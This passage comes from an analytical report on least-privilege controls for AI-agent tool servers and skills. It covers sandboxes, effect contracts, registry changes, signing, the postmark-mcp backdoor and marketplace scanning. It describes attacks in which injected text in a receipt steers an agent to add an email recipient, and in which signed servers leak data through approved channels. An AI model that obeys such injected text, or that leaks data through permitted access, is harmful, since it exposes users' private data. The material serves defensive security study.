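According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex sandbox applies to commands that the agent starts, such as Git and test runners. For tool servers, OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* describes settings that switch tools on or off and require approval for individual tools. According to OpenClaw's *Codex harness*, when the open-source agent OpenClaw runs Codex with its own sandbox active, it disables the user's tool servers because the Codex process still runs outside that sandbox.

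VS Code comes closest to AgentBound. One line in a local server's settings sandboxes it, and further lines specify where the server may write and which internet domains it may contact. The feature works only on macOS and Linux, and only with VS Code's own configuration format, not the portable format that GitHub Copilot uses. VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* presents the sandbox as an optional exercise.

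The VS Code sandbox also restricts file reading less than AgentBound does. Users list the folders a server may write to, but for reading they can only list the folders it may not open, so a server can apparently read any file the user hasn't blocked. Network limits may stop the server from sending a file to an outside site, but it can still return the contents to the model, and another tool could then send them out.

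Turning on this sandbox also makes VS Code approve the server's tool calls automatically. That suits a browser-testing server, where repeated prompts would mostly be a nuisance, but not a server that sends email, because the sandbox has to allow the connection to the mail service and the user no longer sees each message before it goes out. It would be safest to keep prompts for actions like sending email and drop the rest.

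Some users can run a tool server in a container without AgentBound. According to Docker, a local server that its author has packaged as a container image runs in Docker on the user's machine. The container's settings then determine how closely the server's access matches what its job requires. Docker also offers a separate product for running coding agents in isolation.

### Permissions or effects

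AgentBound and SkillGuard failed to stop attacks that used permitted access for the wrong purpose. In *Access Control for Agentic AI* (November 2026), Wei and Xiong argue that permissions are the wrong thing to control. A permission such as "send mail" names an interface, but the user cares about the effect, such as which document reaches which person. They propose that the user grant a set of effects for each task before the agent plans how to do it.

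Let C be the set of effects the user has granted. For each call c, a signed "effect contract", κ(c), lists every effect that the call could have. The basic rule is

permit c only if κ(c) ⊆ C.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an expense summary to their manager, Alice. One of the receipts contains the text "also copy Bob", and the agent tries to. A permission to send mail allows both messages. Under the proposed rule, C includes disclosing the summary to Alice but not to Bob, so the check blocks the second message even if the receipt has fooled the model. If the user had approved both recipients, the text in the receipt could still lead the agent to choose Bob.

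The access an agent needs also depends on the plan it chooses. An agent could prepare a report on the user's machine or upload the records to an online analysis service. Permissions that exactly match the second plan would still be excessive, because the first plan does the job without disclosing the records. Wei and Xiong therefore want agents to compare the access each plan requires before requesting permission for one.

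They prove that no effect outside C can occur if every contract includes all the effects its call can have and every effect has to pass the check. This follows because any effect that occurs is then in its call's contract, and the check permits a call only if the whole contract lies within C.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Someone has to write an accurate contract for each service, and Wei and Xiong concede that contracts for closed services would have to be pieced together from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour. A malicious author could also leave an effect out of the contract. Unless it is sandboxed, a local server can open files without a tool call and so bypass the check. The proposal would therefore need something like AgentBound to confine local servers.

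Controlling effects would catch some of the attacks that AgentBound and SkillGuard missed, such as the redirected cryptocurrency transfer and the forwarded inbox, which both had recipients the user hadn't approved. But it probably wouldn't stop the skill that changed words in a document, because Wei and Xiong define an effect by its action, resource, recipients and amount, and all four could be the same as in a legitimate edit.

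Manifests can already limit some effects. An AgentBound user who restricts a server to one website also restricts who can receive its data. But manifests don't control the details of a call, such as the recipient of an email or the size of a payment.

Wei and Xiong have not deployed or measured their system, and they acknowledge that its overhead is unknown. Bühler and colleagues have run real servers under AgentBound with little delay, so a manifest and a container are the better choice for local servers today. Effect contracts are more promising for email, payments and databases, where a harmful call can use the same connection as a harmless one.

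In Wei and Xiong's proposal, agents can read data and make reversible changes under a standing grant but need fresh approval for effects that can't be undone, such as payments and disclosures. A host application could apply this rule to its own built-in tools without waiting for a full system of contracts. For third-party servers, it would need a more reliable way to identify irreversible actions than MCP's current hints.

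## Registries, signing and changes after approval

After a user approves a tool server, its author can publish a new version. A sandbox with fixed settings would confine the new version to the same files and sites as before. Many local servers run without a sandbox, so the old approval in effect covers whatever the new code does. Whether anyone notices the change depends on what the registry records and what the host application checks.

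### How a server gets into the registry

The official MCP Registry stores descriptions of servers, and the code is hosted elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, an entry contains a server's name and description, where to find it, and how to start it, including any command-line arguments and environment variables. A local server's code usually comes from a package registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A remote server's entry gives its web address.

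Publishing a server takes five steps:

1. The developer uploads the package, or puts the remote server online.
2. The developer writes the entry, a file called server.json.
3. The developer proves control of the server's name. Model Context Protocol accepts a GitHub login for names such as io.github.alice/weather-server. For a name based on a domain, such as com.example/weather, the developer places a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website.
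4. If the entry points to a package, the registry usually looks for a matching server name inside it. This stops people from listing packages they don't control. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires the name in npm and PyPI packages and container images, among others, but not in MCP Bundles, which are zip archives that contain a local server.
5. The registry publishes the entry under a version string that the server hasn't used before. Under Model Context Protocol's versioning rules, nobody can change the version string or the other metadata afterwards.

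These checks tie a listing to a GitHub account or a domain but don't examine what the code does. The registry leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries.

The check is weaker for remote servers. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry doesn't verify control of the remote address, whichever login method the publisher uses. The owner of example.com can publish com.example/weather with an address on any other domain. The registry required the address to match the name until November 2025. A verified name therefore identifies who wrote the listing, but someone else may be running the server.

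### What a host application checks on an update

Host applications are supposed to read from marketplaces rather than directly from the registry. The marketplaces copy the registry's entries, perhaps once an hour. What happens when a new version arrives depends on the kind of server.

A local server may come as an MCP Bundle, which Anthropic says Claude Desktop installs in a single click. The registry entry for a bundle must include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The registry doesn't check the hash, but client software does before installing the bundle. Each new version has its own entry and hash, so the check shows that the download matches the new entry, but not how the new version differs from the one the user approved.

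For an ordinary package, the host application runs whatever command is in its configuration file. If the command names an exact version, the user keeps that version until someone edits the file. Otherwise, the package manager may fetch a newer version the next time the server starts.

The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without updating anything on the user's machine or publishing a new registry entry.

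A host application could compare the tool definitions (names, descriptions and input schemas) that a server sends when it connects with the ones the user approved, but MCP doesn't require this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the lack of any built-in way to check that a tool hasn't changed since the user approved it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a research system that adds its own check by pinning tool schemas before the agent calls them, though a server could change what a tool does without changing its schema.

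### Silent changes in the registry

Kraishan's census of the registry, published in September 2026, covers 72,606 version records. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version, and 4,547 of those (51.1%) changed their description, packages or remote addresses at some point. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. The most common changes, along with moves to a new host, were:

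| Change | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Added a package | 991 | 11.1% |
| Added a remote address | 924 | 10.4% |
| Removed a package | 840 | 9.4% |
| Removed a remote address | 586 | 6.6% |
| Moved a remote address to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description. A rewrite may only correct the spelling or explain a feature better, without giving the server new access. The 40.6% therefore measures how often listings change, and is weak evidence of how often servers gain access.

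The census also misses changes to tool definitions, which matter more. None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. If a new version added a tool that deletes files but kept the same description, the registry's history would show only a new version. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from the servers' source code, but only from one point in time, so there was no earlier set to compare them with.

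The 370 moves to a different host are more serious than edited descriptions, because the new host may receive the user's data and access token. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a host application can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Existing users may not be affected immediately, because the old entry still has the old address and a host application that saved it will keep using it. The risk arises when a host application or marketplace automatically follows the latest entry.

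Kraishan recommends asking for the user's consent again when a server moves to a new host. This would rarely interrupt users, because such moves occurred in only 441 of 37,160 updates (about 1.2%). Asking again after every edited description would produce many more prompts and probably catch very little.

Among the servers that changed, the median time from publication to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That follows only for people who installed the server on the day it was published. Many of the first changes were probably authors tidying up a new listing, and three-quarters came within about a week, so someone who installed a server a month after publication would usually have seen the revised version.

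Silent changes are associated with weaknesses in the code. Among the 6,699 multi-version servers that Kraishan scanned, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without, so if, for example, 6% of the other servers had a finding, about 16% of the silently changed ones would.

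This doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses. Kraishan scanned the code at one point in time, so we can't tell which came first. Kraishan suggests that both may reflect careless development. The ratio also doesn't adjust for the number of versions or the amount of code. A server with more versions has more chances to change silently, and a larger one has more code for the scanner to flag, often wrongly.

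### Unpinned dependencies

An add-on can also change without a new version of its own, because most programs use other developers' packages. An author can pin a dependency by naming one exact version. If the author accepts a range of versions, or any version, a new installation may include code the author has never seen.

Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of the skills in their study declared dependencies, and 2,830 of those (99%) left at least one unpinned. A skill counts even if only one of its dependencies is unpinned, so the 99% is not the share of all dependencies that are unpinned. In 75 skills, a dependency came from a host prone to takeover by an outsider.

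Kraishan's scanner flagged only 2.96% of servers for the same weakness. Part of the gap comes from the denominator, which includes servers with no dependencies. The definitions also differ. The scanner looked for dependencies with no version constraint, so it probably ignored many version ranges that Pandey and colleagues would count as unpinned.

A pinned dependency doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates it. A possible compromise is to install new releases only after a delay. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages, all involving stolen credentials. A strict rule against installing releases less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them. This relies on someone else discovering the attack within a day, and the sample includes only attacks that were discovered. An attacker who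 expected the delay could also program the harmful code to activate later.

### What a hash, a signature and an attestation prove

Suppose a user approves version 1.2 of the invented server that summarises a project's history. Three checks could establish something about the package:

1. **A pinned hash.** The host application computes the package's hash when the user approves it and stores the result. Before a later start, it computes the hash again. If the two match, the package contains the same bytes.
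2. **A signature.** The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and the host application checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed those exact bytes.
3. **A provenance attestation.** A build service signs a statement that links the hash to a source repository, a commit and a build workflow. If the statement is valid and the service is honest, the package came from that source code.

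A hash doesn't identify who wrote the package. It also covers only the files the host application hashed, so a server that downloads more code while running can change its behaviour without changing the hash. A signature is useful only if the host application knows which key to expect, and anyone who steals the key can sign too. An attestation helps an auditor find the right source code, but it doesn't show that anyone has read it. Signatures also don't show which registry a package came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher signs a package once and uploads it to two registries, the signatures in both are identical.

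None of these checks shows that a server's access is narrow. Version 1.2 would pass all of them whether it could read only the project folder or the whole home directory.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm a properly signed server could do. The test tool extracted text from documents by sending them to an approved online service. Hidden code kept documents from earlier calls and added them to the next request, so the service received files it should not have. The signature was valid because the publisher had signed the hidden code along with everything else.

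They ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a system from Meta that restricts the files a server can open and the addresses it can contact. The tool leaked data in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. The configurations with kernel-level controls did block a more obvious tool that sent data straight to an unlisted address. Three trials is a small number, but the result follows from the design, which checks a request's destination but not its contents. In another test, of 91 malicious variants, a list of approved addresses stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's host and none of the 20 that used an approved address.

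### Who signs and attests today

Most of the existing evidence comes from package registries. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with regular releases and found that 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had at least one release with a provenance attestation. The shares are probably lower for packages in general, because the samples favour active projects.

npm also signs every release with its own key. That shows the file came through npm, whoever uploaded it. Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires publishers to sign every file, and Santos-Grueiro found signatures on 99% of its packages. The contrast with optional attestations suggests that adoption depends heavily on whether a registry insists.

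These figures cover software packages of all kinds. The share of tool servers with attestations could be quite different, and nobody appears to have measured it. Kraishan describes signing and provenance as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem but doesn't count how many servers have them.

Evidence also helps only if someone checks it. Since November 2025, pnpm, which installs npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. It is meant to catch an attacker who steals a maintainer's account and uploads a package by hand, without the project's usual build record. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the setting blocked the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. Most blocks were due to legitimate fixes for older versions that maintainers had published by hand.

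The setting can't flag an attack on a package that never had such evidence. In a census of npm malware advisories, only 17.5% of attacked packages had this evidence before the attack. The setting did flag 17 malicious releases, but Santos-Grueiro estimates that 15 of them would have passed the check if the attackers had supplied their own evidence.

Container catalogues go further for some tool servers. Docker provides signatures, a list of components and provenance attestations for the servers it builds itself, but it doesn't control how other developers build their images. Docker (2025) also ties each local server it builds to one Git commit, and its automated checks reject entries without one. The commit's hash depends on the code, so nobody can quietly substitute different code, as they could with a label such as "latest".

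Stacklok makes ToolHive, a program that runs tool servers in containers, and its registry stores a server's expected source. In Stacklok's *From unknown to verified*, the entry for GitHub's own server lists the repository, the build workflow and the certificate issuer. Under the strict setting, ToolHive refuses an image that doesn't match. Matching these details is more useful than only checking that a signature exists, because an impostor can also produce a valid signature.

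Signing is less developed for MCP Bundles. NuGet's page for the bundle tool, *Mcpb.Cli 0.3.5*, lists signing as optional and demonstrates it with a self-signed certificate, which means no outside authority confirms the signer's identity. In March 2026, the developer bryan-anthropic reported that the tool's verification command described every signed bundle as unsigned because a library it relied on had never implemented the check. The developer closed the proposed fix in favour of another contributor's version, but a third developer was still working on the fault in June. The fault's persistence suggests that few people were relying on bundle signatures, since anyone who ran the command on a signed bundle would have seen the error.

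### Adding permissions to the signature

A pinned hash is a crude way to control updates because every new release has a different hash, whether the author has fixed a typo or added access to the user's email. If the host application asked for approval each time, users would soon approve updates without reading the prompts.

A signed capability profile would give the user something more specific to approve. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches one for a file server. It names the server's version, its operations, the permissions it requests and their limits, and how long the grant lasts, and it includes the publisher's signature. To bind the profile to the code, the signature should also cover the package's hash. For version i, the publisher would sign the pair

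(hᵢ, Dᵢ),

where hᵢ is the hash and Dᵢ is the declared access. On an update from version 1 to version 2, the host application could then proceed as follows:

1. Check the signature against the publisher's known key, and check that the downloaded package has the hash h₂.
2. Compute the added access, D₂ − D₁.
3. If nothing has been added, install the update without asking about permissions. Otherwise, ask the user about the additions.
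4. Configure the sandbox to allow only the part of D₂ that the user has approved.

If version 1.3 of the history-summarising server added a connection to a statistics site, the user would see a request for access to that site. A pinned hash alone would show only that the package had changed. The profile would also give registries a history of declared access, which they lack today.

The last step is essential because the publisher writes the list, and a dishonest publisher can sign a false one. A signature prevents others from altering the list and makes it harder for the publisher to deny having written it. AgentBound already enforces a server's manifest from outside the server, so it could do the same with a signed manifest. The hash would have to cover the dependencies too, or a new dependency could change the code without changing the profile.

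Related proposals cover parts of this. *ETDI* (2025) proposes signing tool definitions, because standard MCP provides no way to verify that they are authentic or unaltered. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish an attestation document at a standard web address for the host application to check before connecting. The paper notes that public MCP servers don't currently publish these documents, so for now it relies on a manifest signed on the user's side.

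Even an accurate and enforced profile would not have stopped Aun and colleagues' document tool, which contacted only the service it was supposed to use. Their solution runs each call in temporary copies of the server and gives each copy only the data that its destination may receive. The signed manifest lists the destinations, but the organisation running the agent decides what data each may have, so a false manifest doesn't give a destination more data. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs, and calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The main drawback is that someone has to label the data and decide who may receive it.

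### The postmark-mcp backdoor

In September 2025, Koi, a security company, reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in the real world. The server, an npm package named postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. Its publisher had copied the code from Postmark's own GitHub project of the same name. Koi counted 15 clean versions before version 1.0.16, which added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher.

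The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publisher uploaded the postmark-mcp package on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, two days later. The package was much newer than Koi's account suggests, which says it had become trusted infrastructure and warns of emails leaking "for months".

The scale is also uncertain. Koi estimates that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but calls this a guess that assumes 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads.

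Checking the publisher's name would have helped only an attentive user. The publisher could have passed the official registry's check with a personal GitHub account, and people who installed the package directly from npm would not have seen the registry's version of the name. Because the publisher controlled the package from the start, a signature would also have been valid, and there was no stolen account for pnpm's setting to detect.

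A rule like ToolHive's would have worked better. If the rule had named Postmark's own repository as the expected source, it would have rejected even the clean versions of the copy. But someone would first have had to identify the right repository, and the rule would not have helped if a developer at Postmark had added the line.

Pinning would have protected anyone who had already installed a clean version. But clean versions were the newest available for only two days, and a user who first installed the package after that could have pinned the malicious one. A one-day delay would have worked only if someone had reported version 1.0.16 within a day. Koi also points out that installed copies kept working after the publisher deleted the package from npm.

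According to Koi, nothing else changed in version 1.0.16. The tool's name, description and inputs were presumably the same, so comparing registry entries or signed tool definitions would not have revealed the change.

A capability profile probably would not have blocked the hidden copy either. The server needed to send email through Postmark, and the copy went out through the same service, so a sandbox that allowed only that connection would have let it through. Aun and colleagues likewise state that their system does not prevent harmful commands sent to a permitted destination.

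Wei and Xiong's effect contracts would come closer to addressing the problem because they would limit the recipients. But the agent's call to the server named only the intended recipients, and the server added another afterwards. To block the extra recipient, the limit would have had to apply to the server's request to Postmark, either in transit or at Postmark.

Reading the code would have exposed the change, because the added line contained the extra recipient's address in plain text. Docker cites the case as a reason to check how a server's code behaves, as well as where it came from, before shipping an update.

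## Review before listing

A marketplace could review an add-on's code once for all users before each release, and so catch a backdoor like the one in postmark-mcp. But some marketplaces don't review code at all, and an add-on can pass a check for malicious code while having far more access than it needs.

### What marketplaces check

The official MCP Registry does the least review before listing. It checks that publishers control the names they use, but it doesn't examine code, so it can't judge whether a server has only the access it needs. Its maintainers can remove a malicious server by hand after it is listed. The registry's moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation", because the registry is a community project with few people to do the work. Grounds for removal include malware, illegal content and spam. Under the policy, someone who finds a malicious server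 should report it to the package registry that hosts the code, then open an issue on GitHub.

ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, hides each new release from search and blocks its installation and download until automated security checks pass, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. ClawHub doesn't publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

Accounts conflict on whether ClawHub used to check skills before publication. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied skills collected in March, describes scanning after publication. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation, describes a check before publication. Pandey and colleagues, who scanned the marketplace in July and August, report that ClawHub documented no mandatory review before publication.

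ClawHub also comes closest to testing for least privilege. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes two ratings for each release. The risk level measures how much power the release has, and the audit status is advice to the user on how to react. The audit assesses whether that power is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". But a release with a lot of power can still reach users. In OpenClaw's example, a skill that publishes content gets a medium risk level and the status "Review", and the user decides whether to install it.

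ClawHub's content rules, in OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, mostly ban harmful listings, such as tools for fraud, covert surveillance or impersonation. For the access a skill needs, they mainly require disclosure. They ban skills that need a secret or private key without declaring it, and call for workflows with a clear scope and explicit credentials. An author could satisfy the disclosure rule by declaring a key to a whole account, even if a key with less access would be enough. Users can report undeclared permissions, and staff can then review the listing.

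Pandey and colleagues report that the marketplace skillsmp scans skills automatically at installation, but they took this from its documentation and didn't test it. According to a rival directory, skillmd.pages.dev, skillsmp collects skills automatically from GitHub. If so, many authors never submit anything, and the marketplace has no natural moment to ask them about permissions.

The skill directory skills.sh has partner companies audit every skill it lists and shows the results on the skill's page. It excludes only skills that fail every audit.

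| Marketplace | Main check | When | Test for minimal permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Automatic check of the publisher's name, removal by people | Before and after publication | No |
| ClawHub | Automated audit, staff review of some cases | Before publication, with reports afterwards | Rates whether power is proportionate, but mainly as advice |
| skillsmp | Automated scan | At installation | Not specified |
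| skills.sh | Audits by partner companies | Not specified | Not specified |

### Malicious skills and exposed users

Pandey and colleagues gave each of their 6,309 skills two separate scores. One measures evidence of malicious intent and produces a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. The other, on a scale from zero to ten, measures exposure, meaning how serious the consequences could be given what the skill can reach and how independently it acts. Crossing the two gives this table:

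| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

At the top two levels of exposure, 1,306 skills have a benign verdict and 315 have a suspicious or malicious one. A marketplace that removed the 315 would still list 81% of these skills.

Few of the 1,306 can be malicious skills that the scanner missed. Reviewers read the full text of 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had judged benign and found no missed threats, so probably no more than about 2.1% of the 5,971 skills judged benign, or about 125, are malicious. Even if all 125 were at the top two levels, nearly 1,200 skills without malicious intent would remain there.

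Some jobs need powerful access, so a skill with high exposure doesn't necessarily have excess privilege. The 1,306 skills are good candidates for a least-privilege review, but the table doesn't show how many would fail one. Some low-exposure skills might fail too, for instance by reading a folder they don't need.

Verdicts that a skill is malicious are less certain than verdicts that it is benign. Human review of the flagged skills was unfinished, so Pandey and colleagues report no precision for those verdicts. In 89 repeat scans, the verdict stayed the same 84% of the time. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offered as hacking tools, which a marketplace could reasonably allow for security professionals.

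### Reviewing combinations of access

Reviewing every powerful skill by hand would take a lot of work, since seven in ten listings have at least one elevated capability. Pandey and colleagues propose that marketplaces pick out risky combinations of capabilities instead. Credential access and network access are each less dangerous alone, because a skill needs both to leak credentials. The 397 skills with both deserve a closer look, as do the 628 with the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel.

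A skill might read a report from the user's disk, take an access token from an environment variable and send the report to an online service. This could be what the user wants. A reviewer would check how sensitive the report is, what else the token can do, and whether the destination is the right one. Checking the token is the most useful for least privilege, because the skill's author could often replace a broad token with one that can only upload reports.

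Pandey and colleagues consider these groups small enough to read by hand, which is true of their sample, but a whole marketplace is much larger. If 6.3% of the 67,453 ClawHub skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset had both credential and network access, reviewers would have about 4,250 skills to read. One person would need about 35 working weeks to read them at 20 minutes each, roughly the time AgentBound's researchers needed to write a manifest for one server. New versions would add to the work, but a marketplace could limit later reviews to releases that gain a new combination.

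Finding the combinations requires a reliable list of each skill's capabilities. Skill authors' own lists are too often incomplete, so Pandey and colleagues suggest that the marketplace or an independent assessor derive each list from the skill's files. They haven't built or tested such a system.

The data show that reading and running a skill reveal different problems. At least one method found an exposure risk in 3,339 skills. Both methods found one in 978 of these, reading alone in 1,653, and running alone in 708. Reading found unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, compared with one for running. A test run is better at showing where data actually goes, but it misses code that the session doesn't reach. One group of skills contained a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration, and no test run found it because the skills' instructions never mention it.

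Reviewing skills one at a time also can't catch a risk that comes from combining two of them. One skill might read the user's passwords while another posts text to a website, and the marketplace doesn't know which users have both. Guo and colleagues looked for such combinations among ClawHub's 2,500 most downloaded skills. They assigned risk types, such as data exfiltration, to 499 of the skills and drew a network of these with 75,373 links, in which every skill was connected.

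The network is weak evidence of danger because it links any two skills that share a risk type. With only nine types, some of them very common, nearly any large group of risky skills would be connected. Two skills that could both leak data don't necessarily make each other more dangerous. The host application is better placed to check combinations of skills because it has the list of what the user has installed.

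### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Whatever a marketplace decides to look for, it needs scanners to do most of the looking. Koc and colleagues compared three on the latest public versions of ClawHub's skills, as of 31 May 2026:

| Scanner | What it examines | Share of skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 7.7% |
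| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 48.7% |

Skills.sh excludes only skills that fail every one of its own auditors' checks. If ClawHub did the same with its three scanners, it would lose 468 skills (0.7%). If it excluded every skill that at least one scanner flagged, it would lose 35,600 (52.8%).

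Koc and colleagues emphasise that no two scanners overlap on more than 10.4% of their combined flags. They calculate the overlap between the sets A and B of flagged skills as

|A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

This overlap measure makes the scanners seem to disagree more than they do. Static analysis flagged 4,434 skills and SkillSpector flagged 32,856, so their overlap could have been at most 13.5% (4,434 ÷ 32,856), even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. SkillSpector flagged 3,511 of those 4,434 skills, or 79%. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from SkillSpector flagging half the marketplace. It was the only scanner to flag 26,527 skills, 91% of those flagged by only one scanner.

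The disagreement between the other two is more striking. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, but had only 586 in common.

The scanners also find different kinds of problems. ClawHub's final verdict was "suspicious" for 25,504 skills and "malicious" for 206. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues suggest that malware usually sits in bundled code, which antivirus engines inspect, while SkillSpector mostly checks instructions and declared capabilities. They counted a missing result as no flag, which may exaggerate the difference. Fifty of the malicious skills had no flag from any scanner, and for these ClawHub relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from.

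A language model issued these verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, and the public dataset includes no human labels, so the verdicts aren't an independent test of the scanners. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so both organisations have an interest in the finding that a marketplace needs several kinds of scanner. ClawHub's audit page now combines SkillSpector with a Tencent scanner and OpenClaw's own risk analysis, so the figures describe an earlier arrangement.

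SkillSpector's most common warning is about least privilege. It appears on 9,641 skills, and ClawHub rated almost half of these (4,593) clean. The warning is more common among suspicious skills (20%) than clean ones (11%).

Many of those passes may be right. One clean skill copies meeting notes to the user's disk using the login token of an app the user already has. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills, but the skill discloses what it does. A suspicious skill that controls a Roku television device is the better example of excess. Its author is a known OpenClaw maintainer, and Koc and colleagues see no malice in it. However, it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram, without properly disclosing this or having clear control over who can send them. A user who only wants a remote control doesn't need the Telegram connection.

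### Popularity as a substitute for review

Users who can't review an add-on may judge it by its stars or downloads. Li and colleagues conclude that less popular tool servers are riskier, but their figures show only that most servers have few stars. They report 1,837 "API calls" for servers with at most ten GitHub stars and 57 for those with more than 1,000. Like the study's other counts of calls, these are really counts of servers, and the counts across all star ranges add up to the full 2,562 servers.

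Dividing the number of servers with each kind of operation by the number of servers in the group reverses the picture:

| GitHub stars | Servers | System operations | Network operations | File operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 45% | 59% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 47% | 48% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 68% | 47% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 91% | 68% | 62% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

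Popular servers are more likely to start other programs and open files. This is probably because they do more and have more code, so the scan is more likely to find at least one such operation. The top two groups are small, but the increase in system and file operations is already clear in the group with 101 to 1,000 stars.

Skills show a similar but milder pattern. Pandey and colleagues report an exposure risk in 35.5% of skills in the skillsmp group with the fewest stars and 42.6% in the group with the most. On ClawHub, where they grouped skills by downloads, the share rises from 62.4% to 69.6%. The share with signs of malice has no clear trend on skillsmp and falls from 4.6% to 2.0% on ClawHub. The study left out the most popular skills, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for them.

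Guo and colleagues divided the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub into 25 groups by rank. In each group, their system gave between 20% and 35% of the skills a "conditional" verdict, meaning that someone should review them, and this share showed no trend across the ranks. The paper's claim that over 90% of popular skills "failed to pass rigorous auditing" is misleading because it counts every skill with even a minor finding as a failure, although the system approved about 70% of the skills.

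Kraishan measured flaws rather than capabilities and found that more popular servers were somewhat less likely to have serious ones. In a model that also accounts for code size and project age, each one-unit increase in log(1 + stars) multiplies the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78. A server with 1,000 stars would have about 0.18 times the odds of an otherwise identical server with none.

Popular servers usually aren't otherwise identical. In the same model, each unit of log(1 + files) multiplies the odds by 1.94. Suppose the server with no stars has three code files and the one with 1,000 stars has 39. The larger code base multiplies the odds by 4.6, and

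0.18 × 4.6 ≈ 0.83,

so most of the advantage disappears. This fits the raw data, in which the correlation between stars and the number of findings is close to zero.

Kraishan also divided the servers into ten equal groups by popularity. High-severity findings were most common in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%, and least common in the top group, at 7.5%. Roughly half of all servers have no stars, so every server in the second-lowest group has none. The suggested explanation for the peak, that these servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers, therefore can't be right. The peak must come from some other difference between servers with no stars.

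The three studies of stars don't contradict each other, because capabilities and flaws are different outcomes. A popular server for controlling a web browser may need many powerful operations but also have careful maintainers who fix its bugs. An obscure weather server may need only one network connection but accept requests from anyone. Neither capabilities nor flaws alone measure excess privilege, which also depends on what the job requires. After accounting for size, a high star count is mild evidence against some flaws, but it is no evidence that a server's access is narrow.

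Publishers can also manipulate popularity. ClawHub's rules ban fake accounts, paid engagement and programs that install a skill repeatedly to raise its count.

### What older app stores suggest

Stores for phone apps, browser extensions and voice assistants faced these problems first. Pandey and colleagues cite studies of all three in which developers requested more permissions than they needed, even though each platform had a fixed list of permissions.

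Store review had gaps too. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, cited by Koc and colleagues, found weak vetting and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Developers could also change the code on their own servers after Amazon approved a skill. Remote tool servers have the same weakness, because a reviewer can only examine what a server does at the time of the review.

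These studies show that excess privilege persisted in stores with permission lists, but not whether the stores' rules reduced it. Measuring that effect would require counting requests before and after a rule took effect, or comparing similar stores with different rules. Current skill marketplaces don't provide a good comparison. Pandey and colleagues found signs of malice in 6.6% of skills on skillsmp and 3.6% on ClawHub, but ClawHub's rate had been 6.3% before they enlarged the sample from 862 skills to 2,362. They conclude that these rates show no visible effect of either marketplace's review policy.

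Skill authors now tend to declare too few permissions in their manifests, because leaving one out doesn't break the skill. If host applications began to enforce the declarations, authors would have the same reason as Android developers to request more than they need. A marketplace would then need to check for unnecessary requests as well as missing ones.

### The cost to small publishers

The median publisher in Pandey and colleagues' sample had only one listing, so any time such a publisher spends learning a marketplace's rules helps it publish only one skill. Many publishers presumably earn nothing from their skills.

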